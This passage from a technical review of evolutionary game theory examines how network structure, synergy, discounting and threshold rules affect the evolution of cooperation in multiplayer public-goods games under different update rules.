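For groups of 25, structure lowers the threshold by 36%, about the same as for groups of nine, whereas pair approximation gives a reduction of only 7%. The earlier conclusion that structure does little for large groups therefore applies only to networks with few triangles. Even with many triangles, the threshold on a large regular network can't fall below G/2, because 𝒞 can't exceed 1.

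Triangles make no difference under pairwise comparison. Linked players who have neighbours in common share more groups, so more of their benefits cancel, but cooperators also have more cooperators around them in the remaining groups. The loss and the gain are equal, as in the triangle-free case.

When payoffs have almost no influence, the similarity between two players depends on how recently they copied a common source. The exact calculation derives this from random walks on the network, which explains the difference between the update rules. The pairwise-comparison threshold depends only on the probability that a walk of up to two steps ends where it began. A two-step walk can return only along the same link, which happens with probability 1/k on every regular network. The death-birth threshold also depends on three-step walks, which can return by going around a triangle. Wang and Su explain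 that under death-birth updating, players two steps apart both share groups and compete, so links between a player's neighbours can affect the outcome.

This also explains why pair approximation gives the exact threshold for the four-neighbour lattice, even though that lattice has many loops. Its shortest loops have four links, so a three-step walk cannot complete one.

### Where the approximation fails

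*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) lists the assumptions behind pair approximation as an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone and no triangles in the network. Small populations can raise the thresholds considerably. On a lattice of 25 players with G = 9, the exact death-birth threshold is about 9.9. Structure still helps cooperation in this case, because the threshold for a well-mixed population of 25 is 13.5. Comparing 9.9 with the threshold of 9 for an infinite well-mixed population would wrongly suggest that structure hinders cooperation.

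If players have different numbers of neighbours, there is no single k or G to put into the formulas. Li and colleagues used the average number of neighbours on random networks and found that the rule still worked approximately. These networks were only moderately uneven, so the result is little evidence of how well the rule works on networks with a few very well-connected players. Exact methods based on coalescence times, which trace strategies back to a common source, also work on such networks.

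Weak selection is a more serious restriction. If payoffs strongly affect copying, the make-up of neighbourhoods no longer settles before the share of cooperators changes, and the gap between q_C and q_D depends on the game. In their review, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player prisoner's dilemma on a lattice of 10,000 players under death-birth updating. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population behaves much as it would without selection, and one strategy soon takes over. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors persist together in shifting patterns. The pair approximation has a version for strong selection, but they note that it produces no concise formulas and isn't exact.

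Even under weak selection, pairs don't fully describe the spatial pattern. Wang and Szolnoki point out that patches of cooperators and defectors on a lattice keep growing slowly even when payoffs have no effect. The gap on the four-neighbour lattice therefore doesn't stay at one-third, yet the threshold calculated from that value is correct, so a correct threshold doesn't show that the method describes the pattern correctly.

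The counting argument also relies on every contribution being worth the same amount. With synergy or discounting, two sets of groups with the same average number of cooperators can produce different average benefits, because the benefit also depends on how the cooperators are distributed among the groups.

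## Theory for synergy, discounting and thresholds on regular networks

With synergy or discounting, the total benefit depends on how cooperators are spread across groups. If each contribution to a group is worth twice the last (w = 2), two groups with one cooperator each produce a total benefit of 2b, but a group with two cooperators and a group with none produce 3b. If each contribution is worth half the last (w = 1/2), the totals are 2b and 1.5b. Networks bring cooperators together, so synergy increases the value of assortment and discounting reduces it.

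### Synergy and discounting under death-birth updating

Li and colleagues studied synergy and discounting on regular networks with overlapping groups, death-birth updating and weak selection. They compared a lone cooperator's fixation probability with 1/N to test whether cooperation emerges, and a lone defector's with 1/N to test whether cooperation stabilises.

On a cycle, where everyone has two neighbours and groups have three players, both tests give the same condition:

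b/c > 18/(3 + 4w + 3w²)

The tests give the same result because a lone cooperator's descendants always form one unbroken block. The block changes only at its two ends, which look the same whether cooperators are rare or common.

With more neighbours, the cooperators' advantage depends on their share of the population, x. Li and colleagues simplify the calculation by working out the benefit at the average number of cooperators in a group. Li, Broom and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations*, instead average the benefit over every possible number of cooperators. With synergy or discounting, their method shows that a cooperator earns more than a defector competing for the same site if r > G²/H, where

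H = (k − 1)Q + (wP − Q)[2/(w − 1) + (k² − 1)q_C/k]

P = [1 + (w − 1)q_C]^(k−1)

Q = [1 + (w − 1)q_D]^(k−1)

As before, q_C is the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q_D is the same probability for a defector's neighbour. P is the average of w^i, where i is the number of cooperators among k − 1 neighbours of a cooperator, and Q is the same average for a defector. As w approaches 1, H approaches k + 3, which gives the linear result. The emergence test uses the average of H over all x, weighted by 1 − x, and the stabilisation test uses the average weighted by x.

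The next table gives the resulting thresholds for groups of five. The network has four neighbours per player and no triangles.

| w | Emergence, well-mixed | Emergence, network | Stabilisation, well-mixed | Stabilisation, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

With discounting, it is easier for a lone cooperator to invade than for a cooperative population to resist a lone defector, while with synergy it is harder. This is also true in a well-mixed population, but the network lowers all the thresholds.

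The simpler method is accurate when w is close to 1. With four neighbours, the emergence threshold it gives is off by less than 1% at w = 1.05, but at w = 2 it gives 0.94 instead of 0.82.

Besides the linear game, Li and colleagues simulated w = 0.9 and w = 1.1 on the same networks of 400 players. The predicted thresholds again matched the simulations well, although they were less accurate at w = 1.1 on random networks with an average of ten neighbours. These results support the emergence condition, but the simulations did not test the stabilisation condition.

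The rule is less likely to carry over to networks with a few very well-connected players. *Evolution of cooperation on complex networks with synergistic and discounted group interactions* (2015) reports that cooperators' chance of taking over is highest on such networks when it is below the neutral value, and lowest when it is above. Very unequal numbers of neighbours seem to weaken selection both for and against cooperators.

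### Separating group size from structure

Li and colleagues find that when synergy is weak (w = 1.05), adding neighbours at first raises the r that cooperators need but beyond a certain number lowers it again, so a moderate number of neighbours is worst for cooperation. When synergy is strong enough, the required r falls from the start. They conclude that synergy works "with strangers but not with neighbours", and that synergy and local interaction together can be worse for cooperation than either alone.

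But on these networks G = k + 1, so adding neighbours also enlarges the groups. To find out which change matters, we can compare each network with a well-mixed population with the same group size. The table shows the emergence thresholds for w = 1.05.

| Group size | Well-mixed | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
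| 100 | 9.6 | 9.4 |

The threshold also rises and then falls with group size in the well-mixed population. Both columns peak at a group size of about 45, so moderately sized groups are the worst case for cooperation with or without a network. In a larger group, each player gets a smaller share of the benefit, but later contributions are worth more. With w = 1.05, the value of a contribution doubles only after about 14 further contributors, so the smaller share has the greater effect until groups reach the peak size.

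Nor is the combination worse than either factor alone once group size is fixed. For groups of 40, the threshold is:

- 40 with neither synergy nor a network
- 38.1 with a network only
- 18.9 with synergy only
- 18.0 with both

Li and colleagues also suggest that weak synergy lets cooperators and defectors coexist, as they do in the snowdrift game, where local interaction can hinder cooperation. This can't be right for the game they study, because in a well-mixed population synergy produces a tipping point, while discounting produces coexistence.

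Their prediction can still hold in nature if the number of neighbours determines group size. In their example, microbes share enzymes that diffuse through the surroundings. With weak synergy, cooperators should do best when the enzymes spread very little or very far, and worst in between. But an experiment that confirmed this would not show that synergy fails among neighbours, because faster diffusion also increases the number of cells that share each enzyme.

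For groups of three, the comparison needs no approximation. The emergence condition is b/c > 18/(3 + 4w + 3w²) on a large cycle and b/c > 18/(3 + 2w + w²) in a large well-mixed population. The first denominator is larger by 2w + 2w², so the cycle helps cooperation at every w. It lowers the threshold from 1.64 to 0.78 when w = 2, and from 4.24 to 3.13 when w = 0.5. The stabilisation condition is also easier to meet on the cycle at every w, because the well-mixed condition is b/c > 18/(1 + 2w + 3w²).

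*Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) lists exact coefficients for the cycle that lead to the same condition. *Multi-player games on the cycle* (2012) derives fixation probabilities for any strength of selection.

The cycle is a poor guide to other networks, though, because cooperators on most networks don't stay in one block. Peña and colleagues therefore compared networks with well-mixed populations at equal group sizes for every k from 3 to 100. They used death-birth updating and pair approximation, but let each player earn its payoff from a single game with its neighbours instead of k + 1 overlapping games. Among all games in which players benefit from having more cooperators among their co-players, every game that gave a cooperator a better chance than a defector of taking over the well-mixed population also did so on the network.

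This result strongly supports the view that networks help cooperation in nonlinear games under death-birth updating. However, it relies on pair approximation, and the paper's simulations showed exceptions on networks with many triangles. It also does not cover pairwise-comparison updating.

### The same games under pairwise comparison

With synergy or discounting, pairwise comparison no longer gives the same thresholds on a regular network as in a well-mixed population. Wang and colleagues derive equations for any multiplayer game on triangle-free regular networks under both update rules. For groups of five, the equations give these thresholds for r in very large populations:

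| | Well-mixed | Network, pairwise comparison | Network, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8: rare cooperators spread | 5 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| w = 0.8: full cooperation resists defectors | 12.2 | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| w = 1.2: rare cooperators spread | 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| w = 1.2: full cooperation resists defectors | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

With discounting, pairwise comparison on a network makes cooperation harder to start but full cooperation easier to secure. With synergy, it does the reverse.

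Clustering explains both effects. A rare cooperator in a well-mixed population is almost always the only contributor in its group. On a network, it often shares groups with other cooperators, so its contribution is sometimes the second or third in the group. Synergy makes these later contributions worth more than the first, and discounting makes them worth less.

Clustering also changes which contributions rare defectors withhold. In a well-mixed population, a rare defector's co-players all cooperate, so the contribution it withholds would have been the group's last. On a network, rare defectors share groups with one another, so the contributions they withhold would have come earlier. With synergy, earlier contributions are worth less than later ones, so defectors lose less by withholding them.

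Death-birth updating has the same effects, but its general advantage for cooperators usually outweighs them. Very strong synergy is an exception. In groups of five, once w exceeds about 1.9, full cooperation needs a slightly higher r to resist defectors on the network than in a well-mixed population. A similar problem arises when a public good requires everyone to contribute.

### When everyone must contribute

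Li, Broom and colleagues studied the threshold game in which each player receives b only if the whole group cooperates. In a well-mixed population, a cooperator's co-players all cooperate with probability x^(G−1), so if b exceeds c, there is a tipping point at x = (c/b)^(1/(G−1)).

On a regular network with death-birth updating, the share of cooperators rises if

b[(G − 3)x + 1]^(G−1)/(G − 2)^(G−2) > (G − 1)c

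This leads to three possible outcomes:

- if b/c is below (G − 1)/(G − 2), cooperators die out from every mixed starting point
- if b/c is above (G − 1)(G − 2)^(G−2), cooperators take over from every mixed starting point
- between these values, there is a tipping point

Their main example has five neighbours per player, so G = 6, with c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.01. The two critical values are 1.25 and 1,280, and benefits of 1.1, 10 and 2,000 illustrate the three outcomes. The table adds two intermediate benefits and gives the initial share of cooperators needed for full cooperation.

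| b/c | Well-mixed | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 98% | cooperators always die out |
| 1.5 | 92% | 95% |
| 10 | 63% | 55% |
| 100 | 40% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 22% | any positive share |

The network hinders cooperation when the benefit is only slightly above the cost. Suppose defectors are very rare and a cooperator A competes with a defector B for the site of a dead player, Z. Each belongs to six groups. All of B's groups fail because B defects, so B earns nothing. A's group organised by Z fails because B is in it. The group organised by A succeeds only if Z cooperated, which happens with probability four-fifths because defectors cluster. A's other four groups succeed. A therefore receives 4.8b on average and contributes 6c, so it earns more than B only if b/c exceeds 1.25.

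When defectors are rare in a well-mixed population, the average cooperator hardly ever meets one and so earns b − c per game, which is positive whenever b exceeds c. On a network, a defector harms only the cooperators near it, but these are also the cooperators it competes with. Li, Broom and colleagues similarly explain that defectors in a cluster earn nothing, but neighbouring cooperators may do worse because they contribute to groups that fail.

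The network hinders cooperation only under narrow conditions. When b/c is below 1.25, the well-mixed population keeps full cooperation only if it starts with more than about 96% cooperators. The tipping points for the network and the well-mixed population are equal, at about 85% cooperators, when b/c is about 2.3. Above that ratio, the network needs fewer cooperators at the start because clustering makes groups made up entirely of cooperators more common.

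### Other thresholds

The same method also applies to goods that need fewer contributors. The next table gives the highest cost, as a percentage of the benefit, at which cooperators can persist in groups of five. Both network columns assume four neighbours, no triangles and weak selection.

| Contributors needed | Well-mixed | Network, pairwise comparison | Network, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
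| 1 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 42% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 38% | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 42% | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 75% |

The network lowers the highest cost for every threshold under pairwise comparison, but under death-birth updating it does so only when one contributor is enough or everyone must contribute.

These limits don't show how well cooperators do when costs are lower. If three contributors are needed and the cost is 20% of the benefit, cooperators in a well-mixed population persist only if they start above 24%, and they then settle at 76%. On the network with death-birth updating, they take over from any starting share. With pairwise comparison, they need to start above about 16%, and they then settle at about 84%. The network can therefore help cooperators when the cost is low and hinder them when it is high, even with the same threshold and update rule.

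The effect of structure also depends on how success is measured. In the volunteer's dilemma, one contributor is enough. In a large well-mixed population with groups of five, rare volunteers spread if b/c exceeds 1, but a volunteer is more likely than a defector to take over only if b/c exceeds 5. On the death-birth network, the first threshold rises to 1.33 and the second falls to about 4.5. Structure therefore makes it harder for rare volunteers to spread when the benefit is small, but gives volunteers an advantage over a wider range of population shares when the benefit is larger.

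Peña and colleagues tested the second value by simulating the volunteer's dilemma in populations of 100, with ten million runs for each fixation probability. On random regular networks, the results matched pair approximation. But on rings and lattices with six or more neighbours, cooperators needed a higher b/c than in a well-mixed population.

Pair approximation had predicted only a small benefit from structure in these cases. With six neighbours, it gives a threshold of 6.7, compared with 7 for a large well-mixed population. Peña and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the many loops in rings and lattices. In the linear game, triangles help cooperators under death-birth updating because they surround cooperators with more contributions. In the volunteer's dilemma, contributions beyond the first add nothing, so clustering probably puts redundant volunteers in some groups while other groups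 have none.

Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, found a more general disadvantage in simulations of 300 players, mostly with a threshold of two contributors. Each player raises its own probability of cooperating if the cooperators it has encountered earned more than the defectors, and does not copy its neighbours. Mikkelsen and Bach held group size constant while changing the network, and measured the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which cooperation survived. This ratio was lowest when players were connected only to those nearest them on a ring. Random regular networks differed much less from the well-mixed population.

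Mikkelsen and Bach attribute this to chance. A stable mix of cooperators and defectors fluctuates, and a large enough fluctuation can carry it below the tipping point. A population of defectors doesn't fluctuate, so cooperation can't return in the same way. In their simulations, highly clustered networks behaved like small well-mixed populations, where fluctuations are larger. Their simple estimate of this effective population size, based on the number of nearby players and the amount of clustering, had a correlation of 0.7 with the size they measured.

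This explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't rule out other effects of clustering. If the explanation is right, the equations for threshold games overestimate cooperation in small or highly clustered populations, because they assume a population so large that fluctuations average out.

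## Populations in which only some groups are synergistic

The models of synergy and discounting described above give every group the same benefit curve. Real groups differ in how well their members work together, and the members often can't tell this in advance. Zhu and colleagues give the example of basketball teams built around several stars. The Miami Heat won two championships with LeBron James, Dwyane Wade and Chris Bosh, but the Los Angeles Lakers did not win one with four stars in 2003–04.

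Zhu and colleagues model this uncertainty by making each group synergistic with probability p and discounting otherwise. They conclude that network structure hinders cooperation when few groups are synergistic. This is correct for their model, but the effect is mostly small and probably depends on using pairwise comparison as the update rule.

### The average value of a contribution

In a synergistic group, each contribution is worth 1 + d times the previous one. In a discounting group, it is worth 1 − d times the previous one. The cost of contributing is 1. If n of the G players in a group cooperate, a defector earns on average

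(r/G){p[(1 + d)^n − 1]/d + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − d)^n]/d}

and a cooperator earns the same amount minus 1.

The model redraws a group's type every time it calculates a player's payoff from that group. Under weak selection, only average payoffs affect the direction of evolution, so we can work with the average value of each contribution. Relative to the first contribution, the j-th is worth

p(1 + d)^(j−1) + (1 − p)(1 − d)^(j−1)

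For d = 0.2, this gives:

| Contribution | Average value, p = 0.3 | Average value, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second | 0.920 | 1.040 |
| Third | 0.880 | 1.120 |
| Fourth | 0.877 | 1.242 |
| Fifth | 0.909 | 1.408 |

When 60% of groups are synergistic, each contribution is worth more than the last, averaged across all groups. When only 30% are, the average value of each additional contribution falls at first but has started to rise again by the fifth. It rises because synergy compounds without limit, while discounting can't reduce a contribution's value below zero.

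For the same reason, a larger d favours cooperation even if most groups are discounting. With d = 0.6, the fifth contribution is worth about 6.6 times the first in a synergistic group and almost nothing in a discounting group. If 30% of groups are synergistic, the fifth contribution is still worth about twice the first on average.

Zhu and colleagues use the same d for both types, but in their supplement they let the two values differ in a well-mixed population. They find that the strength of synergy affects the outcome much more than the strength of discounting. A single d represents the results well, except when p is small and r is large.

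### Five outcomes in a well-mixed population

For a large well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh{s[(r/G)V(x) − 1]/2}

where

V(x) = p(1 + dx)^(G−1) + (1 − p)(1 − dx)^(G−1)

V(x) is the average value of a player's own contribution, relative to the first contribution in a group. Cooperators increase when V(x) is above G/r and decline when it is below. When cooperators are very rare, V(x) is 1, so they increase only if r is above G, whatever the values of p and d.

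The equation allows five outcomes. The table shows the examples Zhu and colleagues use to illustrate them, all for groups of five, and adds the equilibrium shares calculated from the equation.

| r | p | d | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | cooperators die out |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | cooperators take over if they start above 67% and otherwise die out |
| 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | cooperators take over |
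| 5.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | cooperators settle at 32% |
| 5.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | cooperators take over if they start above 69% and otherwise settle at 22% |

Zhu and colleagues checked all five cases by simulating 10,000 players, with 20 runs for each starting share. The populations settled where the equation predicts.

The last outcome can't occur if every group has the same constant synergy or discounting factor. It occurs only if the middle contributions in a group are worth the least. Cooperators then have an advantage when they are rare and when they are very common, but not in between. Synergistic groups must be in the minority, and d must be large enough for the value of contributions to start rising again. In groups of five with p = 0.3, d must be above 0.14.

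### The same game on a network

For a regular network with k neighbours per player, Zhu and colleagues use pair approximation, pairwise comparison and weak selection. Their equation can be rearranged into the same form as the well-mixed one:

dx/dt = {s(k − 2)G/[2(k − 1)]} x(1 − x)[(r/G)V(x) − 1]

The average value of a contribution is now

V(x) = [pK(1 + d) + (1 − p)K(1 − d)]/G

where K is calculated separately for synergistic groups, with w = 1 + d, and for discounting groups, with w = 1 − d:

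K(w) = (k − 1)Q + (wP − Q)[1/(w − 1) + (k − 1)q_C]

P = [1 + (w − 1)q_C]^(k−1)

Q = [1 + (w − 1)q_D]^(k−1)

A cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability q_C = [1 + (k − 2)x]/(k − 1), and a defector's neighbour cooperates with probability q_D = (k − 2)x/(k − 1). One term in the printed supplement has a misplaced bracket. With the bracket corrected, the equation reduces to the linear condition r > k + 1 as d approaches zero, which matches the limit stated in the paper.

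The factor in front of x(1 − x) affects only the speed of change. It includes G because players on the network add up their payoffs from G games. Zhu and colleagues used s = 0.1 in their well-mixed simulations and s = 0.02 on networks with groups of five, which makes selection equally strong per game.

The thresholds don't show how long cooperators take to spread. With p = 0.6, d = 0.2 and r = 4.9, rare cooperators die out in a well-mixed population but spread on a network with four neighbours per player. But at the selection strength used in the simulations, the network equation implies that their number doubles only about once per 1,000 updates per player.

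### Why structure draws the thresholds together

As in games where every group has the same benefit curve, clustering often puts rare cooperators in groups together and does the same for rare defectors. A cooperator in such a group adds to contributions from others instead of making the first one, while a defector grouped with other defectors withholds a contribution that would have come before the group's last.

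On a network where each player has four neighbours and plays in groups of five, a rare cooperator A and a neighbouring defector B share two groups, whose benefits cancel when the two players are compared. B's other three groups contain no cooperators, while A's other three each contain at least A, so A benefits from three first contributions that B doesn't receive. One-third of A's neighbours also cooperate, so these three groups contain one second contribution on average. They also contain an average of 0.70 third contributions, 0.26 fourth and 0.04 fifth. Together with the three first contributions, these add up to five, which is also the number of contributions that A makes.

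For the contributions that rare defectors withhold, the proportions are the same in reverse order:

| Contribution | Weight when cooperators are rare | Weight when defectors are rare |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1% |
| Second | 20% | 5% |
| Third | 14% | 14% |
| Fourth | 5% | 20% |
| Fifth | 1% | 60% |

Under random mixing, one column would have 100% on the first contribution and the other would have 100% on the fifth. Clustering therefore puts both rare types in less extreme groups.

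With these weights, d = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the average value of a contribution when cooperators are rare rises from 1 under random mixing to 1.040 on the network. The r that cooperators need falls from 5 to 5/1.040, or 4.81. When defectors are rare, the average value falls from 1.408 to 1.312, so the r that full cooperation needs to resist them rises from 3.55 to 3.81.

The next table compares the emergence and stabilisation thresholds in the two kinds of population.

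| d | p | Emergence, well-mixed | Emergence, network | Stabilisation, well-mixed | Stabilisation, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.00 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.55 | 3.81 | 5.00 | 4.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 5.62 | 5.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.59 | 5.00 | 4.14 |

In every row, the network raises the emergence threshold and lowers the stabilisation threshold. With d = 0.2, the gap between them shrinks from 0.62 to 0.37 at p = 0.3 and from 1.45 to 1.00 at p = 0.6. As Zhu and colleagues note, the network therefore widens the range of conditions that produce full cooperation or full defection, and narrows the range that produces coexistence or tipping points.

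They also say that the difference in emergence is larger when few groups are synergistic, and that the difference in stabilisation is larger when many are. Both claims hold for d = 0.6, but only the claim about stabilisation holds for d = 0.2, because there the network raises the emergence threshold more at p = 0.6 (by 0.26) than at p = 0.3 (by 0.21).

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the network lowers the stabilisation threshold from 5.62 to 5.57, even though resisting rare defectors takes a higher r on the network (5.56) than in the well-mixed population (5.50). The thresholds are higher than these values because cooperators must also get past intermediate frequencies, where contributions are worth even less on average. Clustering helps there by producing more groups with very few or very many cooperators, which reduces the weight of the third and fourth contributions, the least valuable ones.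 These have 68% of the weight at the hardest point in the well-mixed population, when about 70% cooperate, but only 50% at the network's hardest point.

### What "emergence" means here

For p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the network makes cooperation harder to start: rare cooperators need r above 5.21 on the network, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population. The network does not always have this effect.

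For p = 0.6, the emergence threshold is instead the value of r above which cooperators can persist if they start out common enough. At r = 3.7, they can persist in the well-mixed population only if they start out very common, and they cannot persist on the network, where the threshold is 3.81. The network therefore makes established cooperation harder to preserve. But it also makes cooperation easier to start, because a few cooperators can spread once r exceeds 4.81, whereas under random mixing they need r above 5.

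Whether the network helps rare cooperators depends on whether the second and later contributions are worth more or less, on average, than the first. In groups of five, the network lowers the r that rare cooperators need when p exceeds about 0.45 for d = 0.2, or about 0.35 for d = 0.6. With a large d, clustering can therefore help rare cooperators even when only a minority of groups are synergistic.

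### When random mixing does better

Zhu and colleagues use groups of five in their main comparison, with r = 4 and d = 0.6. The table shows the starting share that cooperators must exceed to take over at different values of p.

| Probability of synergy (p) | Well-mixed | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | cooperators always die out |
| 0.3 | 67% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 5% |
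| 0.8 | 14% | any positive share |

Random mixing does better at p = 0.2 and p = 0.3, and the network does better from p = 0.4 upwards. According to the equations, the changeover is at about p = 0.32. Zhu and colleagues varied the starting share in simulations with 10,000 players, and the results agreed well with the predicted tipping points in both kinds of population.

These results support the claim that the network can be worse for cooperation when few groups are synergistic, but its disadvantage is small over most of the relevant range. At p = 0.3, the two tipping points differ by only two percentage points. At p = 0.2, only the well-mixed population can sustain full cooperation, and only if at least 95% of it cooperates at the start. The network's advantage at p = 0.5 or 0.6 is much larger.

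The changeover occurs because the effect of clustering depends on p. When p is low, a cooperator needs several cooperating co-players before synergy outweighs discounting. If the overall share of cooperators is high, random mixing reliably provides such groups, while the network also produces clusters of defectors. When p is higher, smaller groups of cooperators benefit from synergy, so clustering gives them an advantage at a lower overall share.

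### The effect of group size

Zhu and colleagues find that cooperation does well in small groups, worse in moderately sized ones and better again in large ones. Weak synergy alone also produces this pattern, with or without a network. They set r = 5 and d = 0.4 and vary the number of neighbours, k, which makes the group size G = k + 1. Under their equations, cooperators take over if their starting share is above the following values.

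| Group size | p = 0.3, well-mixed | p = 0.3, network | p = 0.6, well-mixed | p = 0.6, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | any positive share | any positive share | any positive share | any positive share |
| 5 | 71% | 74% | any positive share | any positive share |
| 6 | 73% | 76% | 25% | 13% |
| 8 | 65% | 65% | 34% | 29% |
| 10 | 58% | 57% | 34% | 31% |
| 15 | 44% | 43% | 30% | 28% |

In groups of four, r exceeds group size, and cooperators take over from any starting share. At p = 0.3, the tipping point is highest in groups of about six. It is slightly lower in the well-mixed population for groups of five to about eight, and slightly lower on the network for larger groups. At p = 0.6, the network has the lower tipping point whenever there is one.

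Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the extra benefit from synergy with the benefit lost through discounting, each weighted by its probability. For p = 0.3 and d = 0.4, the balance is most negative with four cooperators and becomes positive with six. The comparison leaves out the smaller share that each player receives in a larger group, so it can't by itself predict the group size at which cooperation is hardest.

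The results for large groups depend on synergy compounding with every contribution. With d = 0.4, the fifteenth contribution in a synergistic group is worth more than 100 times the first. Few real public goods are likely to keep growing at this rate, because contributors eventually run out of useful things to add. If benefits levelled off, large groups might not recover as the model predicts.

### What would change under death-birth updating

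Zhu and colleagues use only pairwise-comparison updating, under which a network doesn't change the threshold of the linear game. Any effect of the network in their results therefore comes from how clustering interacts with synergy and discounting.

No study appears to have worked out the thresholds of this mixed game under death-birth updating, although Wang and colleagues' equations would cover it. One can also average Li, Broom and colleagues' formula for a single type of group over synergistic and discounting groups, in the same way as K.

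For d = 0.2, this average gives an emergence threshold of 3.74 and a stabilisation threshold of 3.99 at p = 0.3. At p = 0.6, they are 2.75 and 3.42. All four values are well below their well-mixed counterparts. Clustering still brings the two thresholds closer together, but death-birth updating gives cooperators a general advantage that outweighs the effect that raised the emergence threshold.

The cases that favoured random mixing at r = 4 and d = 0.6 also change. At p = 0.2, cooperators on the network would take over if they started above about 73%, compared with 95% in the well-mixed population. At p = 0.3, they would take over from any starting share. These are weak-selection calculations for networks without triangles, and simulations would need to confirm them. They suggest that a small number of synergistic groups is not enough to make structure harmful, and that the way individuals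 copy one another matters at least as much.

### Giving synergy a fixed place

Because Zhu and colleagues' model redraws group types, a group can be synergistic when one member's payoff is calculated and discounting when another's is. No group stays productive long enough for cooperators to gather around it, which also limits what the model can show about real groups. Under weak selection, the model is equivalent to one in which every group has the same benefit curve, the average of the two types' curves. "Few synergistic groups" therefore means that synergy has little weight in this average, not that a few places in the network are especially productive.

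This assumption suits a team that works together better on some projects than on others. It is less suitable for microbes living near a lasting source of nutrients or for firms in a region with good infrastructure.

Several studies make some differences between interactions more permanent, but none reproduces Zhu and colleagues' game with fixed synergistic and discounting groups. Llabrés and colleagues come closest. They place 2,400 players on hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two players. Players joined by a two-player link play a discounting game, and those joined by a three-player link play a synergistic one, so each group's type is fixed. On average, each player belongs to six pairs and two groups of three.

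Using pairwise comparison, Llabrés and colleagues find that results on hypergraphs where everyone has the same number of links closely match the predictions for a well-mixed population. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' findings, because each player has about ten co-players, so clustering should be weaker than on a network with four neighbours and any shift in the thresholds should be smaller. Llabrés and colleagues also caution that the match reflects their update rule and doesn't make structured and well-mixed populations equivalent in general.

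Their design ties synergy to group size, so it can't separate the effect of fixing synergistic groups in place from the effect of varying group size. It also spreads both types of group evenly across the regular hypergraphs, so synergistic groups never form a region of their own.

Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, study such regions, but in a two-player donation game. Half the sites are permanently rich and half are permanently poor, and cooperators on rich sites provide larger benefits. They simulate populations of 100 under death-birth updating on a cycle and on a square lattice, running each arrangement at least ten million times.

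When rich sites formed one large region and cooperators on poor sites provided no benefit, a lone cooperator's fixation probability was about 8% higher on the cycle and about 4% higher on the lattice than in a uniform environment with the same average benefit. Alternating rich and poor sites like the squares of a checkerboard lowered the probability by about 5% on both. These are relative changes, so an 8% increase would raise a fixation probability of 2% to 2.16%.

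The arrangement hardly affected the benefit-to-cost ratio at which selection begins to favour cooperators. *Asymmetric evolutionary games* (2015) gives a more general reason. It shows that, for several update rules, two-player games with location-dependent payoffs reduce to a single game with the average payoffs when selection is weak. Payoffs then barely influence copying, so cooperators have little tendency to collect in the locations that favour them.

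The same argument probably applies to public-goods games if synergistic groups are scattered and selection is very weak. Zhu and colleagues' thresholds would then change little if each group kept its type. The argument is less likely to hold if synergistic groups form large regions, because cooperators could become common there while remaining rare elsewhere. The average over the whole population would then no longer describe the groups that cooperators belong to.

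Fixed, separate rich and poor regions gave a lone cooperator the best chance of eventually taking over, but they could also delay that takeover the longest. In larger populations, Kargaran and colleagues found that this arrangement often left cooperators at about half the population for the rest of the simulation, even when the benefit was well above the threshold. Checkerboard arrangements reached full cooperation much faster.

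*Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?* (2011) models players on a lattice who each receive a permanently larger or smaller share of the public good. Kargaran and colleagues cite it as a case where differences between players do not necessarily promote cooperation. The underlying game is linear, however, so these differences affect how much players receive, not whether later contributions are worth more than earlier ones.

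Experiments suggest that lasting differences between places can affect cooperation. In *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation*, Stilwell, O'Brien and colleagues (2020) combined theory with experiments on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases iron-gathering molecules its neighbours can use. Populations split among patches with unequal resources maintained more cooperation than populations with the same average resources divided equally among patches. Cooperators did best in the richer patches, which also supported larger populations and so made up more of the total.

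Zhu and colleagues' model excludes this last effect because every site holds exactly one player and no site is permanently better than another. A direct test of fixed synergy would assign each group a permanent type, keep the proportion of synergistic groups constant and vary only whether they are scattered or clustered. Running the test under both pairwise comparison and death-birth updating would show whether cooperators can benefit from a few productive places whose advantage would average out in a well-mixed population.

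## Comparing population structures for any public-goods game

A network can help cooperation in one public-goods game and hinder it in another, so a few examples can't show that one population structure is better than another in general. A single number is enough to rank all structures for two-player games, but games with more players require several numbers, and one structure can then be better than another for some games and worse for others.

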